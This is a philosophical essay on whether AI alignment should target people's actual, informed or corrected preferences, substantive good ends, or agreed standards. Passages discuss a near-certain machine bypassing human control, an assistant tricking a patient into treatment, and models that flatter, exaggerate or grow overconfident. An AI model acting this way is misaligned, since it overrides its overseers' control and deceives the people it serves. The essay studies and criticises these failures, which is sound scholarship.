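A fully informed person may want things that would be useless to her uninformed self. Harsanyi discusses a case from the philosopher James Griffin, in which a man dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. If his informed preference is simply for caviar, the theory seems to imply that we should serve him some tonight, even though he would hate it. Harsanyi replies that Griffin's description of the informed preference leaves out a necessary qualification.

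Peter Railton imagines a fully informed and clear-thinking version of a person considering what she would want her actual self to want in her actual situation. This can differ from what the informed version would want for herself. Someone who knows every street in a city doesn't need a map, for example, but would want a visitor to carry one.

This procedure corrects ignorance and faulty reasoning, and the adviser starts from the person's own motives. According to Sobel, Railton wanted to rule out any account of a person's good that she would find "intolerably alienating". That requirement excludes ends that have nothing to do with her, and it keeps the standard formal. But a vindictive man's adviser may therefore also be vindictive, and know better than he does how to take revenge undetected.

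### Laundering preferences

Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, starts from a problem for any theory based only on how far people get what they want. Such a theory can't distinguish the benefit a starving person gets from a meal from the benefit a sadist gets from being indulged. Laundering preferences means filtering out the objectionable ones before adding up the rest. This changes which wants count without changing anyone's beliefs. The standard for filtering is substantive unless someone can define the objectionable wants without judging them.

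One way to do that is to drop all external preferences, which are preferences about other people's lives, but this would also drop a grandmother's wish for her grandson to recover from an illness. Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. If his external preference is dropped, Ms B can read the book, and nobody has to decide whether his objection to it is a good one.

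In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) considers political, moral, altruistic and antisocial preferences, as well as personal preferences that depend on external ones. For example, a man's request for a particular seat on a train seems personal, but he might make it only because he despises the people in the next carriage. A filter that checks only the request, and not the reason for it, will let it through.

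AI developers may face the same choice when they select data. Gabriel asks whether a system that learns values from human behaviour should learn from everyone or exclude people who are plainly unethical. Excluding them is a form of preference laundering, and it requires someone to make a moral judgement about whom to exclude.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal, an early one from AI safety, would correct the preferences of all of humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A and his volition is for B.

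He then asks what a very powerful AI system should do for everybody, and answers that it should start from humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is what people would wish for under several improvements at once:

- They know more, as Fred would if someone opened the boxes.
- They think faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.
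- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, when really he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.
- They have "grown up farther together", so that the system doesn't predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell.

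The system would act where the resulting wishes agree. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a slight and confused one held by 60%, so agreement is not decided by majority vote. Yudkowsky intended this only as a starting point. The system would first work out what procedure humanity would want it to follow, and might then replace itself. He was still revising the plan as he published it, and warned readers that he might scrap it the next year.

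The standards are partly formal and partly substantive. More knowledge and faster thought are formal corrections. Removing Fred's hatred depends on a value, but the value is Fred's. The clause about growing up together is more doubtful, because Yudkowsky wants it to include social forces "contributing to niceness" and suggests that some influences may not be worth extrapolating, so someone, or some earlier stage of the process, has to decide which ones.

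### Malice and the limits of formal correction

Suppose Colin wants to see his former business partner ruined. His preferences are coherent, he has the facts right, he has thought about it carefully for years, and he has no wish to become more forgiving.

| Procedure | What happens to Colin's wish | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| True preferences, before any exclusion | It stays | Facts and logic |
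| Cognitive psychotherapy | It stays unless vivid facts weaken it | Colin's psychology |
| Fully informed adviser | It probably stays | Colin's own motives |
| Exclusion or laundering | It goes | A judgement that malice should not count |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | It goes if enough other people's wishes oppose it | The decision to count everyone |

A purely formal correction of preferences leaves bad ends in place if they are coherent. Any correction that removes them relies on a value that did not come from information or logic.

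Harsanyi could avoid this problem if he had a formal definition of an antisocial preference. Sen and Williams consider two possible definitions. The first, any preference whose satisfaction prevents the satisfaction of someone else's, would include each tennis finalist's wish to win. The second, any preference that refers negatively to other people's preferences, would include many moral attitudes, among them Harsanyi's own objection to envy. They conclude that his motive for excluding antisocial preferences is simply moral. Harsanyi admits something close to this in a note on the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought that only legitimate interests deserve respect. Harsanyi writes that Nelson gave no clear formal criterion for identifying legitimate interests, but Harsanyi also leaves the problem for another occasion.

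Laundering preferences is also mathematically difficult. A utility function comes from a whole set of consistent preferences, and Sen and Williams point out that it is hard to keep the scale after removing some of them. Suppose a man assigns a new car a utility of 10 if his neighbour has no car and 2 if the neighbour has one. If the difference is due to envy, his laundered utility for the car is 2. But if he is looking forward to giving the neighbour lifts, there is nothing to remove, and his utility stays at 10 when the neighbour has no car. His choices are the same either way, so nobody can launder his preferences without knowing his reasons.

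Harsanyi's best reply is to accept that the exclusion is substantive, since goodwill towards Colin doesn't oblige anyone to help him hurt his partner. But this gives up the claim that corrected preferences let designers avoid judging ends. The exclusion also needs a limit. Sen and Williams note that most utilitarians consider other moral outlooks confused. If preferences that rest on confusion don't count, a pacifist's or a monk's deepest convictions could be left out of the total as errors.

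Yudkowsky instead proposes using each person's ideals to correct their preferences. This works for Fred, who wishes he didn't hate Steve, but not for Colin, so in Colin's case the protection has to come from everyone else's wishes, including his partner's. Whether they provide it depends on what those people would want and on the programmers' decision to include them. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

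### Whether the informed person is still the same judge

In the 1990s Sobel and the philosopher Connie Rosati each criticised the idea of a fully informed self. In Sobel's example, a woman who wanted to compare every first kiss she might have had would need to know from experience what each was like. But after the first few she could no longer experience one as somebody who had never been kissed. Having some kinds of knowledge prevents a person from gaining others, so no single person could have all of them.

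Rosati worries that someone who had absorbed the experience of a thousand possible lives might have a very different character from the person she was supposed to advise. It isn't obvious why her preferences should have the authority to settle what is good for that person. Extrapolating preferences over centuries makes the problem worse. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting and becoming chief with a computer scientist who cares about how a mathematical simulation ends. Yudkowsky also asks whether Fred, who comes from a remote island and has never heard of AI, would recognise the educated Fred who could design an AI.

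Railton's adviser is only a partial answer. She needn't recommend her own way of life, but if her character has changed, her advice will reflect the new one. It is better to require less information. Sobel notes that Williams required only the absence of false beliefs, and that David Lewis required only that the person imagine the option in question accurately. The writer needs to learn why an editor is likely to reject her story, which won't change her character, but she doesn't need to have lived as every kind of writer.

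The objection is therefore strong against accounts that require full information, but much weaker against those that require only relevant information. Sobel himself still thought in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available. But using only relevant information requires somebody to decide which facts are relevant, and that choice can affect the result.

### Why correct preferences at all?

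Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, used an analogy to question the rationale for correcting preferences. A man who uses his watch to tell the time has a good reason to put in a fresh battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a fresh battery could not make the reading more correct. Similarly, improving a person's preferences makes sense if they are a guide to some independent fact about what is good for her. If her preferences determine what is good for her, it is hard to see what improving them would achieve.

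A defender might say that corrected preferences give more plausible answers. Enoch replies that the correction is ad hoc without some further reason for it. He concedes that his argument does not defeat a theory that openly revises the ordinary idea of value.

Regan had asked Harsanyi a similar question twenty years earlier. Why should anyone satisfy the ultimate preferences a person would have, rather than the different ones she actually has? One answer is that she would be happier, but careful thought may replace wants that are easy to satisfy with harder ones. And if happiness justifies the correction, happiness is the real good, which is the view Harsanyi's appeal to preferences was supposed to replace.

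Sobel replies that information gives a person what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of an option. A woman who longs to marry her school sweetheart, unaware of how badly they would get on, wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get. Correcting her beliefs bases her desire on what the marriage would actually be like. Sobel compares this with a careful test of ice cream, in which tasters clean their palates between flavours and try them in varying orders so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't bias the results against the first flavour. The designers can improve the test without knowing which flavour should win.

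Enoch returned to the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's rationale still seems good, though it doesn't justify every correction that some of the procedures make. Regan's artist may know exactly what a life of painting is like, in which case the need for an accurate forecast gives no reason to discount her ambition because of how it began. Colin also has an accurate forecast of his partner's ruin, so the best reason for correcting preferences with information gives no reason to remove malice.

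### Williams on Hare's prudent preferences

Richard Hare, another utilitarian, wanted moral decisions to count people's "perfectly prudent preferences", his name for a kind of informed preference. In the introduction to their collection, Sen and Williams object that people may never come to have these preferences, so a policy that is right by Hare's standard could leave everyone permanently unsatisfied. Suppose the residents of a town want a bypass but would want a railway if they understood the traffic forecasts. If the council builds the railway and nobody ever reads the forecasts, the council has satisfied the residents' perfectly prudent preferences, but they still want a bypass.

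Sen and Williams think that correcting preferences conflicts with the spirit of utilitarianism. The theory appeals to people partly because it takes their wants as they are, and treats ideals, interests and whims alike as preferences of different strengths. It loses much of that appeal once its defenders start adjusting those wants towards something better.

A defender can reply that satisfying people's actual preferences has the same weakness, since Fred will be unsatisfied when he opens box A, the box he asked for. The defender can also require the council to explain the forecasts before it builds anything, so that people have the chance to form the preference it is acting on. This answers the complaint where the facts are simple enough to explain, but not where people would need years of study to understand the reasons or would still disagree after hearing them.

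### How a machine could estimate an informed preference

Harsanyi suggests that a person's actual preferences, and those of other knowledgeable people, are evidence of what she would want if she knew more. In the writer's case, an assistant would have to work out what she wants from her writing, find the relevant facts she lacks, and predict what she would choose if she knew them.

Suppose that 80 of 100 published writers say they were better off with blunt criticism at her stage. The assistant might start with an 80% chance that she would prefer it too. It then learns that she has thanked a friend for harsh notes. If 60% of people who would prefer blunt criticism have done that, compared with 15% of those who wouldn't, the odds that she would prefer it rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or about 94%. Even in this invented example, the 80% may be too high, because the sample leaves out people who gave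 up writing after a harsh review. Harsanyi also warns that some people can't enjoy what most people enjoy, and she might be one of the few who would stop writing if criticized bluntly.

A wrong prediction about an actual choice is exposed when the person chooses something else, but an informed preference concerns a choice she has not faced. Suppose an assistant criticises a writer's story because it predicts that she would want this if she were better informed. If she is annoyed, the assistant may have misjudged her, or she may still lack the facts. Harsanyi's definition makes the problem worse because the observer judges what she would prefer using the best information the observer has. She judges using her own information, so from her point of view her informed preferences are just the ones she already has. If the assistant is wrong about editors, it will also be wrong about her informed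 preferences, and it won't be able to detect the mistake from its own calculation.

The best check is to give the writer the information and see what she does. Yudkowsky lists several ways to help Fred, including opening both boxes so that he can look and secretly moving the diamond into box A, the one he chose. Opening the boxes tests the helper's belief about what Fred wants, because he may look inside and still ask for box A, but moving the diamond secretly does not. An assistant could likewise tell the writer about the repetition and ask whether she wants notes on it.

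Even this check can mislead if the way the assistant presents the facts persuades her instead of informing her. Sen and Williams observe that any institution able to find out people's true preferences will also shape them, and an assistant that talks to millions of people every day would be such an institution. Its developers could test for this by giving similar people the same facts in different words and a different order. If the answers vary with the presentation, the assistant has not found an informed preference.

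If a person hears the facts and still disagrees, Harsanyi would allow others to refuse to help her but seldom to stop her. In his view, we have no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, but we have no right to keep him from drinking by force. Yudkowsky thinks that when one person is helping another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter, because people are too ready to interfere with others for their own good.

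Yudkowsky allows a machine to go further, but with less confidence the harder its conclusion would be to explain to the person as she is now. He wants it to be slower to act on a distant "do this" than on a distant "don't", and to stop and call a programmer when people's wishes are too confused to extrapolate. He also considers appointing a Last Judge, who would see the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But the judge could be wrong too. Most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so a judge who is horrified by the future may have found an error in the machine or may only be reacting from the values of his own time.

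## Aligning AI with good ends or agreed standards instead

Colin would still want to ruin his former partner even after his errors of fact and logic were corrected. Designers who don't want an AI system to help him need a standard that doesn't depend on his preferences. Some philosophers would build substantive rationality into the system, or into its model of the people it serves, so that it can tell good ends from bad ones. Others doubt that people will ever agree on which ends are good, and want AI to follow standards that people with different values can all accept.

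### An Aristotelian assistant

Sparks and Wright take their account of good ends from Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Russell reads this as support for the view that reason judges only means. Sparks and Wright reply that Aristotle compared deliberation to geometry. A geometer who wants to draw a square inside a circle looks for steps that are themselves proper constructions, and if a figure can't be constructed, no such steps exist. Likewise, nobody can deliberate well towards a bad end. An orator's end is to persuade, but for Aristotle that means persuading well, which excludes lying to or manipulating the audience.

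An assistant needs a picture of human reason both to work out what a person is after and to decide how to help. Sparks and Wright compare an assistant that attributes a stable, coherent ranking to people with one that assumes they are trying to achieve what is good for them. They describe four users:

- Ebenezer, the miser, consistently prefers money to everything else in his life.
- Sherlock is addicted to a drug. He judges that he should quit, and nothing compels him to continue, but he does.
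- Carnegie gives large sums to charity because he thinks he ought to, and it pains him every time.
- Emma daydreams about parties and love affairs. She helps one person in need and ignores the next, as the mood takes her.

| User | Preference-based assistant | Aristotelian assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ebenezer | Checks that he isn't mistaken about what he wants, then helps him get richer | Takes his true end to be the right amount of money within a good life, and may refuse to help him get more |
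| Sherlock | Has to decide whether he prefers the drug or quitting, and could conclude either | Goes by his judgement that he should quit, and helps him act on it |
| Carnegie | May see nothing that needs fixing | Helps him come to enjoy giving |
| Emma | Helps her reflect, so that she can find out what life she prefers | Helps her reflect, so that she can learn which ends are good and form better habits |

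The Aristotelian assistant looks best in Sherlock's case, because it holds him to a judgement he shares. A preferentist might try to match it by saying that Sherlock wants the drug but also has a second-order preference (a preference about his preferences) not to want it. Sparks and Wright ask why the second-order preference should win. If Sherlock's only fault is inconsistency, he could equally remove it by ceasing to mind his addiction, and an assistant might help him do that.

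This is a good objection to a purely formal standard. But a preferentist who accepts Hausman's definition can say that Sherlock's considered judgement is better evidence of his total ranking than what he does when the craving comes. This reply gets the right answer without any theory of the good life. Only Ebenezer's case needs such a theory, and there people are most likely to object to what the Aristotelian assistant does.

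Carnegie's case shows that rankings omit how a person feels about what he chooses. The assistant also seems most meddlesome in this case, since he may never have asked anyone to improve his feelings about money. With Emma, the two assistants might do the same things for months. They would start to act differently if she thought it over and settled on parties, with no inconsistency in her preferences. Sparks and Wright add that even if Emma's behaviour matched a virtuous person's exactly, she would still be a wanton unless she acted for good reasons. An assistant therefore couldn't tell from her behaviour alone whether it had succeeded.

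This makes the learning problem harder, as Sparks and Wright admit. Their assistant has to learn what people choose and how those things contribute to a good life, and inferring good ends from behaviour is less reliable than inferring preferences. Programmers could simplify the task by picking some wise people for the machine to imitate, but they might pick the wrong ones or too few.

Sparks and Wright reply that the difficulty of the approach isn't necessarily an argument against it, because nobody has yet developed the formal tools for it. Their reply has some merit, since a hard target can be better than an easy one that points AI in the wrong direction.

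If a preference-based assistant gets Ebenezer's preferences wrong, he can tell it so, and his complaint is evidence of the mistake. An Aristotelian assistant may treat the same complaint as a symptom of his greed.

### Respecting a bad choice

*Humanity Compatible* (Wright, 2023) starts from Immanuel Kant's concept of "humanity", people's capacity to act out of respect for moral law. Wright thinks an AI system should model people as having this capacity. In Wright's example, a patient refuses a treatment because he fears the pain, although he knows it would be good for him overall.

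Wright argues that, on the economic view, a frightened patient's refusal of treatment can only be a mistake that better information would correct. An assistant that holds this view may conclude that he really wants the treatment, and force or trick him into having it. A Kantian assistant would assume that he wants to get well and needs the treatment to do so, but not that he has chosen it. It would first respect his refusal, then help him with his fear.

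A defender of Russell can answer that the machine must also count the patient's preference not to be tricked. But then the result depends on how strong that preference is. Suppose he gives the treatment a value of 100 and being tricked a value of -30. A machine that maximises the satisfaction of his preferences will trick him, and will stop only if he rates being tricked below -100. For Wright, the patient's refusal settles whether he has the treatment, whatever these values are. This is a clear advantage over any view that counts consent as one more quantity in the total.

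The Kantian assistant is harder to build than it sounds. Gabriel pointed out in 2020 that rights may be difficult to guarantee in a system trained to maximise a reward, and that Kantian theories require an agent to understand what a reason is. Language models now discuss reasons fluently, but this does not show that training can make a system refuse an action whatever the benefit. Developers could test for this by raising the stakes across otherwise identical cases and checking whether the system ever starts to manipulate the patient.

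### Humanistic ethics

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) argues that machines should not make some decisions, even if they would make them well. Like other critics, he objects that adding up preferences can mean sacrificing a few people for the enjoyment of many. His alternative emphasises plural values, procedures and participation.

When values are plural, there may be no single best option to optimise for. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery, for example, even if no one career is best for her. Tasioulas applies this point to research that treats differences between judges' bail decisions as noise. Such research tends to treat a bail decision as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, but a judge may also consider how serious the charge is and who depends on the accused. Some of the variation may come from reasonable judges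 weighing these factors differently.

Procedures matter more in some decisions than in others. A patient with a suspected tumour mostly wants an accurate diagnosis, whoever or whatever makes it. A defendant has a reason to want a human judge even if a machine would be less biased, because the rule of law, as Tasioulas understands it, partly consists of citizens holding each other to account.

Tasioulas appeals to participation in response to theories that identify a good life with an end state such as satisfied preferences. A government could make people content by putting a drug in the water supply, but they would have done nothing to achieve that contentment. He thinks well-being consists largely in succeeding at worthwhile activities, so a basic income wouldn't fully make up for the loss of jobs unless people found something equally fulfilling to do.

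It is fairly easy to check whether an institution follows this advice, since anyone can see whether a defendant had a human judge. But the advice is more useful for deciding where to deploy AI than for training an assistant, because it gives little guidance on what to tell the writer about her short story.

### Control and paternalism

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want the machine itself to reason about which ends are good. They argue that a machine that efficiently satisfied pointless preferences wouldn't be intelligent. They agree with Russell that the machine should be uncertain, but think that a machine responsive to reasons would have a better basis for its uncertainty than Russell's machine does.

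Uncertainty keeps a machine under human control only if the machine treats people's judgement as reliable. As the off-switch example showed, a robot that is nearly certain its action is good will bypass anyone who isn't almost always right. People may be that reliable about what they want, but they are much less reliable about what is worth wanting, so a robot whose objective depends on what is worth wanting has more reason to overrule them.

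Sparks and Wright reply that a machine would always need to learn about virtue from people, because only humans have human virtues and only a courageous person knows exactly what to do when afraid. This gives the machine a reason to keep consulting people in general, but it doesn't give Ebenezer a veto, since they say the machine should not learn what is good from obviously vicious people. A machine could learn from wise people and still take control from everyone else.

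They consider answering the charge of paternalism by saying that people would be grateful afterwards, as Sherlock might be if someone had stopped him taking the drug. They prefer other answers, and acknowledge two serious objections. The first is that people have a right to make their own mistakes, so only Sherlock's actual consent could justify interfering with his voluntary choices. The second comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that reasonable people will always disagree about the good life because the questions are hard, and that citizens who recognise this don't impose their own answers on each other.

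Sparks and Wright respond that an assistant needs some conception of the good to avoid helping people do harm. But they concede that a thinner conception than theirs would be enough, such as John Stuart Mill's, under which the assistant would defer to people except when their choices would harm others. They also admit that a thin version of their own view might hardly differ from Mill's.

That concession removes most of what made the Aristotelian assistant distinctive. Under Mill's rule, the assistant helps Ebenezer make money. The distinction between interpreting a person and assisting him remains. The assistant can suspect that Ebenezer would be happier with less money and more friends, and ask him about it, without deciding for him.

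### Fair principles

Gabriel sets substantive rationality aside because people disagree about which ends, if any, are rational. Many philosophers would say that someone who neglects his health and relationships to spend his life counting blades of grass is irrational. Others deny that reason can judge ends, and philosophers who believe it can don't agree on which ends it supports. Gabriel argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, evidence and argument wouldn't persuade everyone else, and building the theory into powerful AI could become a form of domination. He therefore considers three ways to choose principles fairly.

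The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare. But rights against violence, though widely supported, offer little guidance on most of what an assistant does. Rights to health care and education would offer more, but fewer people accept them.

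Published codes of AI ethics also overlap less than they seem to. Gabriel cites a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who examined 84 documents and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. They also found substantial disagreement about what these principles mean and how to apply them. For example, two companies could both endorse fairness while one means unbiased procedures and the other means sharing the profits. Few of the documents came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

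Another way to choose principles for AI is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose without knowing their place in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want it to leave room for human control. They might also insist that AI benefit the worst-off, since any of them could be in that group. The veil prevents people from favouring themselves, but nobody can actually go behind it, so any claim about what people would choose there is a prediction.

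The remaining option is to combine people's actual views, which runs into a mathematical problem. Suppose three equally large groups rank three priorities for an assistant:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Candour | Privacy | Comfort |
| B | Privacy | Comfort | Candour |
| C | Comfort | Candour | Privacy |

Majority preferences can be circular even when each person's preferences are consistent. For example, two-thirds of people might prefer candour to privacy, two-thirds privacy to comfort, and two-thirds comfort to candour. Gabriel notes that Kenneth Arrow and others proved more generally that any rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective one violates some very mild conditions. He is more hopeful about discussion and voting on basic principles, which can give those principles legitimacy even though no voting system is perfect.

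Gabriel also says that a good process would give detailed guidance, remain acceptable once people had seen it in practice, include everyone willing to cooperate, and allow for the possibility that most people are wrong about something important. These are tests of the process, so a developer would still need to check whether the AI system followed the principles.

Tasioulas argues against Rawls that how to respond to reasonable disagreement, and what respect it calls for, are themselves ethical questions, so appealing to disagreement can't replace taking a stand on ethical truth. He is right, and the objection applies to Gabriel too. Gabriel's starting point, that people are free and equal, is a moral claim that some people reject. But it is enough for Gabriel that more people can accept this claim than would accept Aristotle's account of the good life.

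### Standards for social roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues narrow the task by asking what standards suit a particular role. People who disagree about how to live can often agree about what makes a good tutor or editor. The writer's assistant could follow an editor's standards without needing a theory of what makes her life go well. Those standards would include telling her, without cruelty, that the middle of her story repeats the opening, and letting her decide whether to change it.

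They propose that the people a system affects should negotiate its standards. This is a contractualist view, which justifies rules by whether the people living under them could accept them. One contractualist test compares objections one person at a time. In the earlier case of public humiliation, adding up gains and losses favours the 10,000 spectators. But each spectator would lose only 0.01 under a rule against humiliation, while the victim would lose 50 under a rule permitting it, so his objection is 5,000 times as strong as any one spectator's.

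Judging an AI by the standards of its role also helps avoid paternalism. An accountant helping Ebenezer with his tax return should not ask when he last saw his friends, though a companion might. To check an AI editor, developers could ask experienced editors whether a good editor would have made its comments, which is a different question from whether the writer liked them.

The weakness of this approach is that a role can have bad standards. Doctors once routinely hid cancer diagnoses from their patients and thought it good practice. A general-purpose assistant also has several roles, such as editor, doctor and friend, and no profession has settled what it should do when those roles conflict.

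### Thick models of value

Whatever standards people agree on, a machine needs some representation of them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) criticises the two usual kinds. Preference rankings mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Plain text, such as the written principles some developers give their models, has no fixed account of what a value is, so slogans can be treated as values. Vague rules also fail in new settings, as when a moderation system bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

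They propose thick models of value, which would give values and norms an explicit structure while leaving open which ones people hold. A grammar similarly constrains how sentences are formed without determining what anyone says. Such a model should distinguish lasting values from passing tastes, represent norms and goods that people share, and apply old values to new situations. For example, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about her health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life, and take this into account when advising her about a diet she wouldn't enjoy.

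One version describes a value by what a person pays attention to when she acts on it. For the writer, valuing good prose might mean noticing whether each character has a distinct voice and whether each scene is needed. She could read and correct this description, and developers could test whether it predicts what she would endorse in a case it doesn't mention, neither of which is possible with a bare ranking.

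Edelman and colleagues also want institutions to use these models, because a company can distort what its users care about before any AI system is involved. For example, a wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in a recommender system, then a count of daily users, then quarterly revenue.

They concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations. A harder problem is deciding what counts as a value. They want models to recognise values that most people would accept as legitimate, such as love and responsibility. This standard excludes compulsive scrolling, but it is less clear that it excludes Colin's wish for revenge. He might describe that wish as a matter of honour, which many societies have considered a value.

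### Whether agreement brings preferences back

If standards are legitimate because people accept them, what people want still affects the outcome. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, raise this objection against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, arguing that when the parties to a negotiation have bad values, the procedure may endorse those values. They point out that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and that this is the majority view in some countries.

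Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting jobs through personal connections was common. This shows how widespread people think the practice is, but many of them may hate it. Stronger evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe at work was never justifiable.

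Defenders of agreed standards can say that accepting a rule is different from wanting an outcome. A negotiator has to propose rules that others can accept, and people who would suffer under a rule can refuse it, however many others like it. This keeps out many bad preferences, but it depends on who takes part. Children don't negotiate, so parents who believe in hitting them might agree on a rule allowing it without hearing the strongest objection. People who have adapted to having little may also accept terms they should refuse.

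The contractualist can answer that a rule must be one nobody could *reasonably* reject, and that a child, or someone speaking for her, could reasonably reject this one. I think this is right, but it relies on a judgement about what is reasonable that doesn't come from the agreement.

Agreed standards can therefore reflect bad preferences if their defenders accept whatever people actually agree to. Defenders can try to prevent this by first excluding unreasonable demands, but then they rely on a substantive value, as Harsanyi did when he excluded malice. Gabriel accepts something like this reliance when he says that AI may need constraints against oppressive practices even when those practices have widespread support.

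### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan want to avoid the problem by making competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness non-negotiable goals. As long as it meets these, an assistant can adapt to local customs and legitimate differences, such as how much weight a culture gives to family obligations.

They want each part of the floor to answer to something other than approval:

- For competence, developers choose a measure of results in advance, such as whether a business plan produces a viable business.
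- For accuracy, they score the system's forecasts against what happens.
- For honesty, they compare the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities, and check whether rewording the question changes the match.
- For lawfulness, they ask whether rules apply predictably and equally to everyone. The system must not fabricate evidence or help with bribes.

The test of accuracy works because some scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting exactly what she believes. Suppose the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes rain is 70% likely and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound more confident or flatter her listener, she expects 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. The test of honesty is less certain to work, because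 it assumes that a model's internal probabilities amount to its beliefs.

Kazeev and Phan make competence the objective and treat the other three as constraints on how the system may pursue it because, they argue, a system judged only by results would learn to tell beneficial lies. Suppose a drug cures 60% of the people who take it, and 50% of patients take it if they hear the truth but 80% do if the assistant exaggerates. Out of 100 patients, 30 would be cured if the assistant were honest and 48 if it exaggerated. A large enough benefit could outweigh honesty if honesty were one goal among several, but as a constraint it rules out the exaggeration whatever the benefit. The assistant then has to encourage patients by choosing what to emphasise and when.

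They admit that developers can't enforce this perfectly. Users would abandon an assistant that refused to write a persuasive sales pitch, so it is allowed to write one but not to invent a customer's testimonial.

Kazeev and Phan answer the objection that the floor reflects Western values by saying that its parts track external benchmarks, whatever their cultural origin. This is convincing for accuracy but less so for lawfulness, because officials can apply an unjust law predictably and equally. Kazeev and Phan say they don't require obedience to every statute, but then they need a criterion other than predictability to identify the unjust ones.

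A bigger problem is that the user's goal determines what counts as competence. Kazeev and Phan say that the floor has "an objectivity of means, not of ends". An assistant could therefore help the person who puts ruin first to lose her home and friends, and do so competently, accurately, honestly and within the law. Hitting a child at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so lawfulness alone wouldn't stop an assistant from helping with that there. Kazeev and Phan keep separate safety limits on lawful but harmful requests, but those limits depend on a judgement about harm that doesn't follow from their four goals. The floor protects well against flattery and deceit, but users' preferences still determine the ends.

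### AI that supports flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) is by a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They think that minimum standards aren't enough, because an AI system can break no rules and still do people little good. They compare most alignment research to psychology before it began to study well-being as well as illness. They want AI to remain safe and to support human flourishing, which they take to include health, relationships, meaning, character and satisfaction with life.

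Their answer to paternalism is that users and communities should decide what flourishing means to them. One person can ask for an assistant that simply follows instructions, while another can authorise one that holds her to her long-term goals. The writer might tell her assistant in the morning to be blunt about her stories, even if she asks for praise at midnight. If it then criticised her story, it would be following her instructions, which she could change.

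Sherlock's wish to quit has no special authority merely because it is a preference about a preference, but it gains some from his consent if he asks an assistant to help him keep to it. He must still be able to withdraw that consent, or the assistant will be enforcing an old preference against a new one.

Letting users set their own goals for an AI addresses the complaint about paternalism, because it gives their wishes a large role again. Ebenezer, for example, can authorise an assistant to make him as rich as possible. Laukkonen and colleagues don't want AI to satisfy preferences regardless of whether they are appropriate, but the more firmly designers enforce that limit, the less say users have over the goal.

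Measuring success is also difficult. Laukkonen and colleagues say that current tests of flourishing mostly consist of single questions and answers, and call for studies that follow users over time and record changes in mood, loneliness, skill and independence. They also suggest short-term signs, since such studies are slow. One is whether an assistant helps someone finish a task while teaching her to do it alone. Developers could compare the first drafts the writer produces without help before and after six months with the assistant. If she enjoys every session but her unaided drafts get no better, the assistant will have failed in a way that her ratings don't show.

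## What training AI on preferences does in practice

Since 2025, researchers have run several large experiments to test whether AI systems please people without serving them well. The results could be evidence against using preferences as a target, or only against the way developers measure preferences.

### What preference training has improved

Developers adopted preference training because it made models much more useful. A language model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions. In 2022, OpenAI published its results from training GPT-3 to follow instructions, partly by RLHF. Raters preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. Training on ratings should raise ratings, but the trained models also made up information about half as often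 as the original (21% of the time against 41%) when the task was to work from a supplied text, as in summarising. Their training also included example answers written by people, so these improvements can't be attributed entirely to the ratings.

Laukkonen and colleagues want alignment to aim at more than safety, but they credit existing methods with large gains. They report that early language models refused almost no harmful requests and that current ones refuse more than 97%. The methods they credit include filters and written principles as well as preference training.

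Even critics of RLHF, such as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, accept that it has made answers more popular and less harmful. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also cite evidence that models are often overconfident after RLHF. Before it, a model's confidence tends to match its accuracy, so when it is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time.

When someone asks for a three-line summary, the answer she rates highest is usually the one she wanted. Problems arise with requests where a pleasant answer differs from a good one.

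### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

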